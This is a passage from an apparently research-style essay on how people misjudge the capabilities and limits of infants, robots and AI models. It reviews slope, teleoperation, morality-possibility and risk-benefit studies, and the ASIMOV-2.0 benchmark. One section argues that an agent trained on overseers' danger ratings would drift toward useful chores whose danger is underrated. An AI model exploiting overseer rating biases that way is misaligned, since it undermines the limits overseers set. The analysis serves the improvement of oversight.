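Crawlers' willingness to try also depended on what the adults offered. On slopes at their measured limit, they set off on 93 per cent of trials when two adults cheered and held out toys and cereal, but on 36 per cent when the mother encouraged them without any of these. Measuring what an agent can do by letting it try therefore underestimates its ability if it doesn't want to try. The comparison still shows how small an error would use up a 2° margin.

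### Mothers of girls and mothers of boys

An earlier study did test the babies. In *Gender bias in mothers' expectations about infant crawling*, Mondschein, Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2000) asked mothers of 11-month-olds which slopes their babies could crawl down and which they would attempt, then put the babies on the same slopes moments later. Mothers of girls underestimated their babies' performance and mothers of boys overestimated it, although girls and boys performed identically.

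An engineer who checked only the average error across all the babies could miss this, because the errors for girls and boys partly cancel. If the estimates were used as limits, they would block girls from some slopes they can crawl down and allow boys onto some slopes they can't.

A large multinational study of children between 4 and 24 months old, cited in the review *Women's Health Across the Lifespan*, supports the finding that girls and boys crawl equally well. It found no sex differences in the major motor milestones. Parents elsewhere may not make the mothers' mistake, however. *Caregiver perceptions of child development in rural Madagascar* compared 3,361 caregivers' views of their children with the children's scores on a developmental questionnaire, ranked within each community. About 49 per cent of the caregivers overestimated their child and 8 per cent underestimated, and the child's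 sex made no detectable difference. But the questionnaire covers development in general, so it can't show whether these caregivers would have misjudged a slope.

Even on the ramp, the difference in expectations for boys and girls did not replicate. Mothers in the 2000 study expected boys to take more risks than girls, but in the 2007 study, parents of boys and parents of girls expected nearly the same amount of risk-taking. Ishak and colleagues suggest this may be because the earlier study asked only mothers, and only about expectations. The added question about permission is an unlikely cause, though, because parents answered it last, after they had stated their expectations. Including fathers is not an obvious cause either, because the 2007 analysis found no difference between mothers and fathers in expected risk-taking. The later study had only 15 girls and 19 boys, so it may also have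 missed a modest difference.

If mothers decide what to allow based on what they believe their infants can do, those who overestimate their sons' ability by more than their safety margin will let them onto slopes that are too steep. Parents of boys kept a larger margin in the 2007 study, which might offset some of the overestimate, but neither study measured what parents believed, what they allowed and what their infants could do in the same families.

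### When infants take their mothers' advice

A parent's mistake about a slope does harm only if the baby acts on it. Babies also judge the slope for themselves by looking at it, touching it and trying out positions at the edge.

The best-known experiment on how babies use advice dates from 1985. Mothers stood on the far side of a 30 cm drop covered with safety glass and kept a fixed expression while their 12-month-olds crawled towards it. When the mother looked joyful, 74 per cent of the babies crossed, and when she looked afraid, none did. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, doubt that this shows babies asking for help with a hard case. Crawlers of that age can manage drops of 6 to 23 cm, depending on the baby, so 30 cm was clearly too deep for most of them. The glass also hid mistakes, because 11 of the 17 babies who saw a frightened face went over the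 edge before turning back and would have fallen if the glass had not been there.

*When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, 2008) tested 24 infants aged 18 months on real slopes fitted to each child. Most of the infants had been walking for several months. In the first phase, an assistant made the ramp 6° steeper after each success and 4° shallower after two failures or refusals in a row, until the researchers could identify the steepest slope the child walked down at least two times in three. These limits ranged from 12° to 40°, so a slope that was easy for one child was impossible for another.

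In the second phase, the mother sat beside the bottom of the ramp. For one block of trials she encouraged her child to walk down, and for another she tried to stop the child, as if the ramp were a sheet of ice. In each block the child faced slopes at the child's limit, 10° shallower and 10° steeper, as well as slopes of 4° and 50°. An experimenter walked alongside to catch any child who fell.

On slopes at the limit of their ability, the children set off on 74 per cent of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 27 per cent when their mothers discouraged them. The advice made no significant difference on the other slopes. The children walked down the two safe slopes on about 91 per cent of trials and the two risky ones on about 12 per cent. At their limit, 19 of the 24 children set off more often when encouraged than when discouraged. Four children ignored their mothers on every slope,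 and none followed their mother's advice on every slope.

The mothers' advice contained no information about the slope, because the researchers had told them to ignore its steepness. To check that they had, 18 members of the laboratory watched short clips of the mothers without seeing the ramp. They could tell encouragement from discouragement 89 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance at guessing whether the slope was safe, borderline or risky. On slopes at the limit of their ability, the children were therefore following advice that was unrelated to whether the slope was safe. They evidently knew when they were unsure, but they had no way of knowing that their mothers weren't judging the slope.

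Of the 46 children who started, 22 did not provide usable data, mostly because they became fussy or didn't finish the trials, so these results come from the more patient children. Because the sample was small and the test for significance was strict, the study could also have missed a weak effect of advice on the safe and risky slopes.

It is also unclear how close a slope must be to a child's limit before the child follows advice, since the researchers tested only steps of 10°. A child who ignores advice about slopes 10° from their limit has some protection against a parent who is badly wrong. But a mother who is wrong by 3° gives bad advice about slopes near the limit, where the child is most likely to follow it. The range of slopes on which children follow advice can also widen. Karasik and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds wearing slippery Teflon-soled shoes became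 unsure of themselves on slopes of up to 15° and did what their mothers said.

Adolph and colleagues tested experienced crawlers at 12 months and found that they refused most slopes beyond their limit whatever their mothers said. Discouragement mainly made them too cautious. On a 4° slope, which all of them could manage, attempts fell from 98 per cent of trials to 75 per cent when their mothers discouraged them.

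Adolph and colleagues also tested 25 infants of the same age who had been walking for about five weeks on average. These novices could walk down slopes of only about 12°, but they stepped onto the 50° slope on roughly three quarters of trials when their mothers encouraged them, and on about half when their mothers told them not to. Karasik and colleagues studied 30 infants at the edge of real drops and also found that novice walkers took their mothers' advice inconsistently, and only at extreme heights. A mother who judged the slope perfectly could not have kept these children safe by saying "no", and they escaped injury because an experimenter was there to catch them.

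## Operators judging where a robot can pass and what it can climb

Operators of rescue robots have to judge what a machine with wheels or tracks can do, often while seeing only its camera feed. After the attacks on the World Trade Center in September 2001, rescue teams sent such robots into rubble that was too dangerous for people. Butler (2008), in *Perceiving Aperture Widths During Teleoperation*, recounts that the operators struggled to judge whether a robot would fit through an opening, and even to tell a piece of twisted metal from a firefighter's boot. The robots often got stuck, which wastes time and can make the rubble less stable.

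### Fitting through a gap and driving through it

In 2011, Keith Jones, a human-factors researcher at Texas Tech University, published experiments with Brian Johnson and Elizabeth Schmidlin in which participants drove a rescue robot through openings in various structures. According to *Practice can make search-and-rescue robot operators more accurate*, a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, participants accurately judged the robot's size relative to the opening even without training, but they overrated their ability to drive it through. An earlier experiment had also found accurate judgements of the robot's dimensions but inaccurate judgements of control.

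To judge whether a robot can pass through a gap, an operator compares the gap's width with the robot's. If the gap is wider, the robot fits, whoever is driving. Whether the robot can climb something depends on both its body and its controller, meaning whoever or whatever steers it.

Suppose a 40 cm wide robot must pass through a 50 cm opening, which leaves 5 cm on each side if the robot is centred. If the driver's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the robot gets through without touching on 68 per cent of runs. A driver who believes the standard deviation is 2.5 cm expects to succeed on 95 per cent, but would need an opening of about 60 cm to succeed that often with the real error. Measuring the robot again would not help, because the driver has misjudged their steering accuracy rather than the robot's width.

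Participants got better with practice at judging what they could drive through. This can happen either because drivers learn how badly they steer and lower their expectations, or because their steering improves until it matches their expectations. In the example, a driver whose error shrinks to 2.5 cm becomes accurate without changing any answers.

Experience of control also helped in a wheelchair experiment. Participants practised in the same wheelchair for about two minutes before judging what was possible in it. Some wheeled themselves, while an experimenter pushed the others. Those who had wheeled themselves judged more accurately.

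The controller of an agent in training is its policy, which changes as the agent trains. An overseer who approves a 50 cm gap for a robot that steers too clumsily to get through is wrong, but the same answer may be correct a month later, when the robot steers better. Labels of this kind go out of date even if the robot's body stays the same. An overseer who has driven the robot by joystick may also judge the gap by their own steering rather than the policy's.

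### Looking through the robot's camera

Operators who judge size accurately from one view may not do so from another. In a 2006 experiment at Clemson University, which Butler summarises, a robot drove forward 2 m and stopped 1.5 m from an opening, and participants said whether it would fit. When they looked directly at the scene, they were slightly too strict, rejecting some gaps the robot could pass through. When they looked through its camera, they accepted some gaps that were too narrow. In another Clemson experiment, 12 students also accepted smaller gaps through the camera than when looking directly.

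Operators can make large errors when they judge gaps through a robot's camera. Butler describes an experiment with cameras at three heights on a robot that needed 58.0 cm to pass without touching either side. On average, participants judged the narrowest passable gap to be 47.8 cm with the lowest camera, 50.9 cm with the middle one and 50.7 cm with the highest. With the lowest camera, a position common on search-and-rescue robots, an average operator would need a safety margin of more than 10 cm. An engineer who had tested operators standing next to the robot would have concluded that they needed no margin.

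One reason may be that people use the height of their own eyes to judge the size of things. In a 1987 experiment that Butler reviews, people stood on blocks 10 cm thick and judged the highest seat they could sit on. At first they answered as if they were still at their normal height. Their estimates approached the true limit over repeated trials, between which they could walk about on the blocks. An operator at a screen sees from the robot's height but doesn't walk about at that height.

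The Clemson experiments give conflicting evidence on whether operators misjudge the gap or the robot. In one, participants slid wooden blocks apart to reproduce the width of the gap, and they were accurate with either view. If they still accept gaps that are too narrow, they must be underestimating the robot's width or comparing the two widths incorrectly. But the 12 students who used both views made the gaps too wide, which could explain why operators accept gaps that are too narrow even if they judge the robot correctly.

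Participants judged more accurately and more consistently when the front of the robot was visible in the picture. To find out how this affects the perceived gap, Butler showed 32 students 60 short videos of gaps between 15 and 105 cm wide, filmed from 1, 2 or 3 metres away. The students reproduced each width on a pulley. The best-fitting lines were

estimated width = 0.769 × actual width + 8.5 cm (front of the robot visible)

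estimated width = 0.775 × actual width + 13.5 cm (front of the robot not visible).

Butler's robot was 39.5 cm across at its widest. By these formulas, a 35 cm gap looks 35.4 cm wide to students who can see the front of the robot and 40.6 cm wide to those who can't. If both groups know the robot's width, the first will rightly reject the gap and the second will wrongly accept it. A 90 cm gap looks only 78 and 83 cm wide to the two groups, but both would still correctly judge that the robot fits. A student's average error over all widths would therefore be a poor measure of the risk of accepting a gap slightly too narrow for the robot.

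Butler also compared videos of the robot driving forward with still views and found no difference. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier Clemson experiment, in which participants who couldn't see the robot's movement could not tell how wide the gaps were.

Better equipment has not removed the problem. In *Distance Estimation in a Telepresence Scenario Using a 360° Monoscopic Camera*, Weidensager, Brade and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people a headset showing live video from a camera 1 metre above the floor, on a robot 60 cm wide. Participants could look in any direction and drive up to a metre from the gap. Each judged five gap widths four times, for a total of 64 judgements per width. When the gap was 56 cm, participants wrongly judged that the robot would fit 40 times out of 64. When it was 65 cm, they wrongly judged that the robot would not fit only 3 times. Weidensager and colleagues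 note that this overestimate of gap width agrees with the Clemson group's journal article, *Perception of Robot Passability With Direct Line of Sight and Teleoperation* (Moore, Gomer and colleagues, 2009).

They suspect the low camera is responsible. If people with eyes at 160 cm assumed that the camera, at 1 metre, was at their own eye height, everything would look 1.6 times its real size, and a 56 cm gap would look 90 cm wide. Hardly anyone would then have rejected the gap, but people did so in 24 of the 64 judgements. People must have corrected for most of the height difference or relied on other cues.

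The same participants also judged distances to an object, and their error depended on how they answered. They overestimated by 11 per cent on average when they drove the robot to a given distance, but came within 1 per cent on average when they named the distance in metres. Even with the same robot and camera, a correction worked out for one form of question may not suit another.

In half the trials, the picture included a grid to help participants judge distances. At the 56 cm gap, 44 per cent of judgements were correct with the grid and 31 per cent without it, but across the tasks it gave no reliable benefit. Eleven of the 16 participants still felt it had helped. An overseer with such false confidence might choose a smaller margin than before.

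Judgments of reach have similar problems. In a simulation of a bomb-disposal robot, 12 people judged whether its mechanical arm could reach a target. The scenes ranged from a plain object with almost no cues to its distance, as in murky water, to a textured object casting a shadow on textured ground. The estimated range of distances over which answers shifted from mostly "reachable" to mostly "unreachable" was about twice as wide in the plainest scenes as in the richest. The near end of this range hardly moved, so nearly all the extra uncertainty was at the far end. People with a poor picture were no more cautious about near targets, but they sometimes approved far targets that people with a good picture would have rejected.

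### Bigger wheels and lighter robots

When a robot drives itself, what it can pass through or climb doesn't depend on the operator's steering. Jones, Schmidlin and Wheeler (2012), in *Can users judge the stair-climbing abilities of two-wheeled self-balancing robots?*, found that people could tell the abilities of short and tall robots apart and judged them accurately. This suggests that people may be able to judge what a new robot can do without first seeing it attempt the task.

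Later experiments with wheeled robots had more mixed results. Participants watched short videos of robots approaching a step and said whether each one could climb it. One experiment varied the size of the wheels relative to the step, and another varied the robot's weight. Participants correctly judged that lighter robots and robots with larger wheels could climb taller steps, but the limits implied by their answers differed significantly from the robots' real ones. The students who judged long jumps showed the same pattern.

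A little mechanics shows why the order is so much easier. Suppose a wheel of radius r rests against a step of height h, and something pushes it horizontally at the axle with force F. To get up, the wheel has to pivot about the edge of the step. The push acts at a distance r − h from that edge, while the weight W holds the wheel back at a distance √(r² − (r − h)²). The wheel starts to rise when

F(r − h) > W√(r² − (r − h)²).

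If k is the push divided by the weight, the highest step the wheel can climb is

h = r(1 − 1/√(1 + k²)).

With a radius of 10 cm and a push equal to the weight, the highest step a wheel can climb is 2.9 cm. Doubling the radius while keeping the weight the same raises this limit to 5.9 cm, and halving the weight instead raises it to 5.5 cm. Anyone can guess that both changes help, since large wheels roll over kerbs that stop small ones and light things are easier to lift. But the limit also depends on how hard the robot can push, which people may not be able to tell from its appearance. Real robots are also more complicated, with factors such as slipping tyres and a second pair of wheels.

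Expertise may help only a little. In five experiments, Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (*Understanding wheel dynamics*, 1990) found that students badly misjudged how wheels move, both when solving problems and when watching wheels in motion. Bicycle racers and physics teachers had similar misunderstandings. These experiments did not involve climbing steps, so they don't explain the errors about robots, but they are a reason to test experts as carefully as anyone else.

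### A robot that makes conversation

A robot's wheels and weight affect whether it can climb, but people also judge its physical abilities from unrelated behaviour. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal in a kitchen while an actor washed dishes nearby. Depending on the version, the robot asked the actor about a basketball game, warned that it was about to move backwards, did both, or kept silent. It dropped the meal in half of all versions.

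Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the robot could do 14 physical tasks, including laundry, lawn work and child care. Dropping the meal affected these ratings, as it should. But speech also raised them, especially small talk, even though talking about basketball didn't make the robot more physically capable. If people used these ratings to decide which chores to allow, a friendly voice would lead them to approve chores the robot couldn't do safely.

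In a separate study, the researchers doubled the robot's speed, so that it fetched the meal in 1.15 minutes instead of 2.3. This was a large technical advance at the time, but the average rating on the seven-point scale rose only from 3.66 to 4.00, which was not a significant difference. Cha and colleagues call this under-perception. But some participants reasonably commented that speed made no difference to the robot's ability to do other tasks. Fetching a meal twice as fast is little evidence of whether a robot can look after a child.

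The two results are easier to reconcile if people form a general impression of how humanlike the robot is. Conversation adds to that impression, but a robot that takes over a minute to fetch a meal still looks slow. Judging one action and one limit, such as the heaviest tray the robot can carry, leaves less room for this impression than rating the robot on "laundry". Cha and colleagues did not test narrower questions, so it is a guess that they would weaken the effect of speech.

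### What a robot can see and hear

A robot's perception is also limited. Someone who wrongly thinks a robot has seen them may walk into its path. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) ran four experiments with 155 participants to test how well people judge these limits.

In the basic version, participants watched a video of a humanoid robot facing two baskets, one of which held a ball. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was. If participants thought the robot had seen the move, they should expect it to point at the new basket, and otherwise at the old one. The researchers tracked participants' eyes to see which of the robot's arms they looked at before the robot moved.

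With an opaque curtain, 11 of the 13 people whose eye movements showed a prediction assumed that the robot could not see through it. With a transparent curtain, 4 of 10 expected the robot to have missed the ball being moved. In a third version, the curtain was opaque but the containers made distinctive noises. All eight people who gave a prediction expected the robot to work out from the sounds where the ball had gone. To do that, the robot would have to hear the sounds and connect each one with a container. Participants apparently assumed that the robot had human hearing and understanding, without evidence of either.

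These groups are small because most participants didn't look at either arm in time. The robot in the videos also had no working vision, so the researchers couldn't score the predictions against a real ability. They could only show that people would have been wrong about a robot whose senses differed from human senses.

In the third experiment, one such robot always pointed correctly despite the opaque curtain, and another failed despite the transparent one. Only 26 per cent of participants' first predictions were correct. This rose to 64 per cent after they had seen the robot answer once, and stayed between 69 and 75 per cent over the next three trials. Most of the improvement therefore came after one demonstration. However, participants may not have learned much about the robots' eyesight. They could have done as well by noticing that a robot was always right or always wrong, which would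 be useless in a new situation.

In the last experiment, the researchers told one group what the robot could and could not perceive. That group got 63 per cent of its predictions right, against 44 per cent in a group without the information. The difference was not significant overall, although being told that the robot could see through opaque things did significantly improve predictions on the trial it concerned. With only 74 predictions, the results are compatible with anything from no benefit to an improvement of about 40 percentage points. A written list of a robot's limits may help, but an engineer can't assume that overseers who have read one will apply it.

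### When the judge is a model

Models have trouble applying stated limits too. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety tests for models that might control robots or assist people through smart glasses. In one part, the model receives a picture, along with a description of a particular robot's physical limits. The description might say that each arm can carry 10 kg, objects between 10 and 20 kg need both arms, and anything over 20 kg is too heavy. The model then has to point to the objects the robot can handle.

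This is easier in one respect than the rescue operators' task, because the model is given the robot's limit and only has to judge the objects against it. Yet the models, which dated from around September 2025, broke the stated constraint in 38.6 to 75 per cent of the 164 test cases. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp and could not lift anything that would rotate out of its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grasp the object. The gripper's shape and type accounted for 26 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's violations, the largest share, and 20 per cent of GPT-5's, tied for the largest.

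The same models were much better at recognising dangers that don't depend on the robot's body, such as a pill near a toddler, than at judging what a clamp can hold. Given a written scene based on hospital injury reports, the three models identified the likely type of injury 92 per cent of the time on average. The best models' accuracy fell to 74 per cent when they had to judge how an action would affect the risk.

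A violation rate of 38.6 per cent means that the model pointed at one or more forbidden objects in 38.6 per cent of cases, not that it misjudged 38.6 per cent of the objects. If a picture contains four forbidden objects and the model has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving each, it fails on about 34 per cent of such pictures. The rate also ignores false blocks, so a model that never pointed at anything would have a violation rate of zero.

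Some violations may come from misunderstanding the question. In one case, the robot had a sensitive gripper that must not touch anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a climbing rope with a glowing, smoking section. A baseline model identified the section as hot and noted that the robot had to avoid it, but then pointed to that section because it had misread the task as finding objects that broke the rule. An engineer who saw only the score would have tried to teach the model about heat, even though it had judged the rope correctly.

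Jindal and colleagues reduced such failures with very little data. They wrote worked examples for 200 more pictures, in which the model lists every object, marks each one as satisfying or breaking the constraint, and only then points to the permitted ones. They then trained the model on these examples, followed by reinforcement learning that penalized every answer that included a forbidden object. Its violation rate was then lower than that of any major model, and its reasoning was half as long. Its general pointing accuracy did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that it had merely learned to point at nothing.

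The marks are violation labels for single objects, and they separate the judgement of each object from the final answer. But people wrote both the training labels and the test answers by looking at pictures that another model had generated, so they couldn't check properties such as an object's weight. The tests therefore measure agreement with human raters, who may misjudge a robot's grip much as operators misjudge a gap. Requiring strict agreement between raters removes ambiguous pictures, but not mistakes that nearly all of them share. Since the 200 training pictures came from the same process as the test, the trained model may have learned some of the raters' mistakes along with the robot's limits.

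Tests in which a robot has to act can expose mistakes of this kind, because the robot will fail to lift a suitcase that is too heavy for it even if every rater thought the suitcase was light. *IMBench* (2026) points out that tests of physical reasoning usually end with an answer, often to a multiple-choice question. Its own tasks require the robot to manipulate objects, with different grippers and sometimes two arms. Some tasks involve properties that are hidden at the start, or changes that force the robot to revise its plan.

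## Whether people keep "can", "may" and "prefer" apart

The operators who misjudged a gap and the students who misjudged a jump were wrong about what a body could physically do. An overseer can also misjudge what an agent can do because of their opinion of the action. Someone who finds a chore pointless may call it dangerous, and someone who finds an action shocking may say that the agent couldn't do it. The parents at the ramp gave separate answers to "can", "will" and "may", but an experimenter had asked them all three questions in turn and explained how they differed. An overseer who labels behaviour for a living is more likely to answer the same question repeatedly.

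### Calling wrong actions impossible

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, compared hurried and unhurried answers about what a person could do. Participants read short stories about people with a problem and judged whether various solutions were possible. In an example from Phillips (2017), Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. He might hail a taxi (ordinary), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), teleport (impossible), sneak onto public transport (immoral) or sell the car in exchange for a ride (irrational). The studies used 144 such actions. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had time to think.

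Hurry made people much more likely to call immoral actions impossible, but made no real difference to their judgements of ordinary actions. Published accounts differ on the numbers. In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips says hurried participants called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, while the others rarely did. According to Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), hurried participants called as many as half of the immoral actions impossible, and participants with more time still did so for a quarter.

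In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) independently repeated the experiment and found the same effect. It depended on how immoral the action was, for example killing a person or torturing a child. They had expected a wartime setting, in which killing enemy soldiers is permissible, to change what people called possible, but it did not do so in the way they predicted.

In a later study from Phillips's laboratory, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, 192 people judged 240 new actions. Hurried participants again called more of the immoral and irrational actions impossible, but they also called more of the physically impossible actions possible. An overseer in a hurry may therefore wrongly approve some actions as well as wrongly rule out others.

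The participants may have used the word "possible" loosely rather than held false beliefs about the world. Someone who says "I can't just take her lunch" means that taking it would be wrong, not that they are physically unable to. Cushman suggests that people use "possible" for the options worth considering, and an engineer could guard against that by defining the word. Phillips found a similar pattern with "could", "might" and "may", but people use these words loosely too, so this doesn't settle whether the error is in the participants' beliefs or their wording.

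If a robot uses the answers only to decide what to attempt, this error often does little harm. A delivery robot that has learned that it "can't" shove its way through a queue will behave as people want. But the robot loses an option when an overseer rules out an odd solution that would have worked, like selling the car for a ride. If that solution is also safe, ruling it out is a false block.

The error is more serious when engineers use capability judgements to decide which safeguards to build. An overseer who thinks a robot couldn't push a person over will not ask for a guard against it. Asking overseers to list what the robot might do may not help. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. Such a list is therefore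 most likely to omit harmful actions.

Few overseers have to answer in 1.5 seconds, which is the best reason to doubt that the effect is large in practice. The stories were also about people, and participants may find it harder to imagine a decent person stealing than a machine knocking someone over, since they don't expect a machine to have scruples.

Without a deadline, people can make finer distinctions than most labelling tasks require. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), participants could tell improbable, impossible and inconceivable events apart. Boiling an egg with ice is impossible, for example, while boiling one with a Tuesday is inconceivable. But when participants rated how likely the events were, they gave impossible and inconceivable ones essentially the same rating, close to zero. A rating scale can therefore hide a distinction that people are able to make.

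Adults may have to learn to separate "can" from "may". The 240-action study cites experiments in which children aged three to five judged that stealing was impossible and would require magic about as often as they said this of breaking a law of physics. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* reports that children also largely equate what could happen with what has happened, although they were somewhat more willing to say that a person could have a pet peacock than that anyone ever had. An adult who has never seen a robot open a jar may likewise conclude that it can't, but these experiments don't test that.

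### Permission under time pressure

The 240-action study also tested whether people distinguish different ways of asking about permission. Another 584 participants each answered one of five questions about every action: whether it was okay, whether it was morally acceptable, whether others would approve of it, whether to allow it, or whether the person should do it. In one story, Emily discovers that the cake she baked for her son's class contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. Postponing the party for a month would be acceptable, but few people would say she should do it.

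For each question, the researchers calculated the share of participants who said yes to each action, then correlated these shares for every pair of questions. Among immoral actions, the average correlation was .23 when people took their time and .83 when they answered within 1.55 seconds. Unhurried people thus distinguished between whether an action was acceptable and whether somebody should do it, while hurried people ranked the immoral actions in much the same order whichever question they answered.

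People were also less willing to permit improbable, irrational and impossible actions when hurried, but hurrying made no detectable difference for immoral ones. One of the improbable actions was for Emily to discover a nut-free cake in the house, which would not be wrong. An overseer who forbids an action because it seems unlikely makes a false block, and an agent trained on such answers would avoid harmless but unusual actions.

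Random answers may have contributed to the effect on "can", but they can't explain the whole pattern. If hurried participants sometimes pressed a button without reading, they would call more immoral actions impossible and more impossible actions possible, because both rates would move towards 50 per cent. But answers to different questions also became more correlated, which random answers would not cause. In some cases, willingness to permit actions moved away from 50 per cent.

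There is also evidence that people distinguish obligation from ability. In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, participants said that people had moral obligations whether or not they were able to fulfil them, although they took ability into account when assigning blame. Many philosophers hold instead that a person can't have a duty to do something impossible. If overseers think as the participants did, an engineer can't infer from "the robot must catch the falling cup" that the robot is fast enough to catch it. An engineer who reads a list of duties as a list of abilities would make false passes.

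### Liked tasks look safer

When asked about safety, people can also confuse how dangerous something is with how good it is. Riskier activities tend to have greater benefits, because people ban or abandon activities that are dangerous and useless. But people usually rate the activities they consider riskier as less beneficial. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people base both ratings on a general feeling of liking or disliking, which psychologists call affect.

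They first tested this with a deadline. Fifty-four psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, such as cars, pesticides and surfing. About half the students had 5.2 seconds per rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings for each item averaged −.37 with the deadline and −.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlations were −.71 and .07. Hurried students who saw more benefit in drinking tended to see less risk, while the other students' ratings were almost unrelated.

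The evidence on time pressure is weaker than these averages suggest. When the researchers calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the averages were −.45 and −.33, and the difference only approached significance. The two groups also worked at similar speeds, about 4.4 and 5.5 seconds per risk rating. Since even the students without a deadline answered quickly, the study can't show how much of the connection would remain if people thought for several minutes.

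In their second study, Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a paragraph about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated both again. A paragraph about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its judged risk from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised the judged benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention benefits.

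Individual students' ratings were less consistent than the averages. The paragraphs moved the rating they were about in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how information about risk changed ratings of benefit, and vice versa.

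| Participants read that | Rating of | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| benefits are high | risk | −0.62 |
| benefits are low | risk | −0.14 |
| risks are high | benefit | −1.01 |
| risks are low | benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four changes are in the predicted direction, but learning of low benefits did not make a technology seem riskier. Judged risk fell slightly instead. People may simply give lower risk ratings the second time, so some of the 0.62-point fall after learning of high benefits may have had nothing to do with benefits. The 0.48-point gap between the two groups is a more cautious estimate of how much benefit information matters. Efendic and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the deadline.

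These results suggest that an overseer who likes a task will underrate its danger, which produces false passes. There is less evidence for the opposite error, calling a task dangerous because it seems useless. Reading about a risk also affects preferences, because people who have just done so rate the benefit lower. An overseer who compares two behaviours after a safety briefing may therefore undervalue what the riskier one achieves, even if told to ignore safety.

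The false passes would be particularly harmful in training. Suppose an overseer rates the danger of chores from 0 to 10, the agent may do anything rated 5 or lower, and each point of usefulness takes 0.2 points off the rating. These numbers are invented. Two chores have a real danger of 6. One has a usefulness of 2, gets a danger rating of 5.6 and is blocked, while the other has a usefulness of 8, gets 4.4 and passes. In general, if c is the real danger, r the usefulness, k the effect of one on the other and d the limit, the agent may do anything for which

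c − kr ≤ d, or c ≤ d + kr.

The real limit therefore rises with the reward, whereas a constraint should hold however large the reward is. An agent trained to be useful will look for the most useful chores it may do, and these are the ones whose danger the overseer underrates most. With usefulness capped at 10, a safety margin of 2 would keep every chore within the intended limit. But it would lower the limit for a chore of usefulness 5 from 5 to 4, blocking some safe ones.

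Time to think may not be enough to prevent this, because the participants who read the paragraphs had no deadline. Specific questions might help more. The participants rated the risk of a whole industry to society, with little evidence and no definition of a harmful event. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may understand "risky" as "bad". An overseer who has to say whether a gripper will drop a cup has less room to express a general opinion. The same would apply to the robot whose small talk raised people's ratings of its ability to do laundry.

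These experiments also don't show that feelings cause the change. People might instead reason that a technology with large benefits must be well regulated, and they would sometimes be right. For training an agent, the cause matters less than whether overseers' danger ratings depend on how useful the action seems. An engineer can test this by describing the same action to two groups of overseers, telling one group that it is part of a valuable task and the other that it is part of a trivial one.

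### Choosing, rejecting and rating

Even when overseers only have to state a preference, the form of the answer can affect which option they favour. An engineer with two pieces of behaviour can ask which one to keep or which one to discard. If discarding one is equivalent to keeping the other, both questions should lead to the same result.

The psychologist Eldar Shafir reported in *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) that people can judge the same options differently when asked which to choose than when asked which to reject. In one problem, participants decided a custody case between a parent who was average in every way and a parent with striking strengths and weaknesses, such as a very close relationship with the child but a lot of work-related travel. When the question was who should be awarded custody, 64 per cent picked the second parent. When it was who should be denied custody, 55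 per cent also picked the second parent. If the wording made no difference, these shares would add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 119. Shafir proposed that people look for reasons in favour when they choose and reasons against when they reject.

This would predictably distort overseers' preference comparisons. Overseers choosing between a mediocre robot and one that cleans a kitchen brilliantly but breaks a plate would favor the second too much if asked which to keep, and too little if asked which to discard.

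The prediction has not held up well. In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) gave Shafir's eight problems to 1,026 people. Two problems produced effects like the original ones, two produced opposite effects and four produced none, so the average effect was about zero. The results suggest that the wording can matter in particular cases, but they did not reproduce the general rule that options with strong merits and faults are both chosen and rejected more often.

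An engineer therefore has no reason to apply a standard correction for Shafir's effect. If the effect is unreliable among untrained people answering short written problems, there is even less reason to expect it among trained overseers who have watched both behaviours and know what to look for. An engineer can also check for it easily by asking half the overseers which behaviour to keep and the other half which to discard, then seeing whether the "keep" and "discard" shares for each behaviour add up to 100 per cent.

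Choosing and rating can also give different results. In a preference reversal, people choose A over B but rate B higher. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports such reversals when people without medical training judge how ethical treatments are. The researchers warn that findings about moral judgement from one task may not apply to other tasks. If engineers train a reward model on comparisons and a cost model on ratings, a disagreement between the two models may therefore come from the different answer formats rather than a real conflict between usefulness and safety. High agreement between raters would not rule this out, since raters who all use the same format can share its bias.

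It isn't clear which way this would distort an overseer's answers, or whether training would reduce it. Professionals with a written standard for what counts as ethical might rate and choose more consistently than members of the public, who have to decide during the experiment what "ethical" means. The starting position of the device people use to answer can also affect their answers. Parents set steeper limits on a ramp when it started out vertical.

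### Looking and calculating

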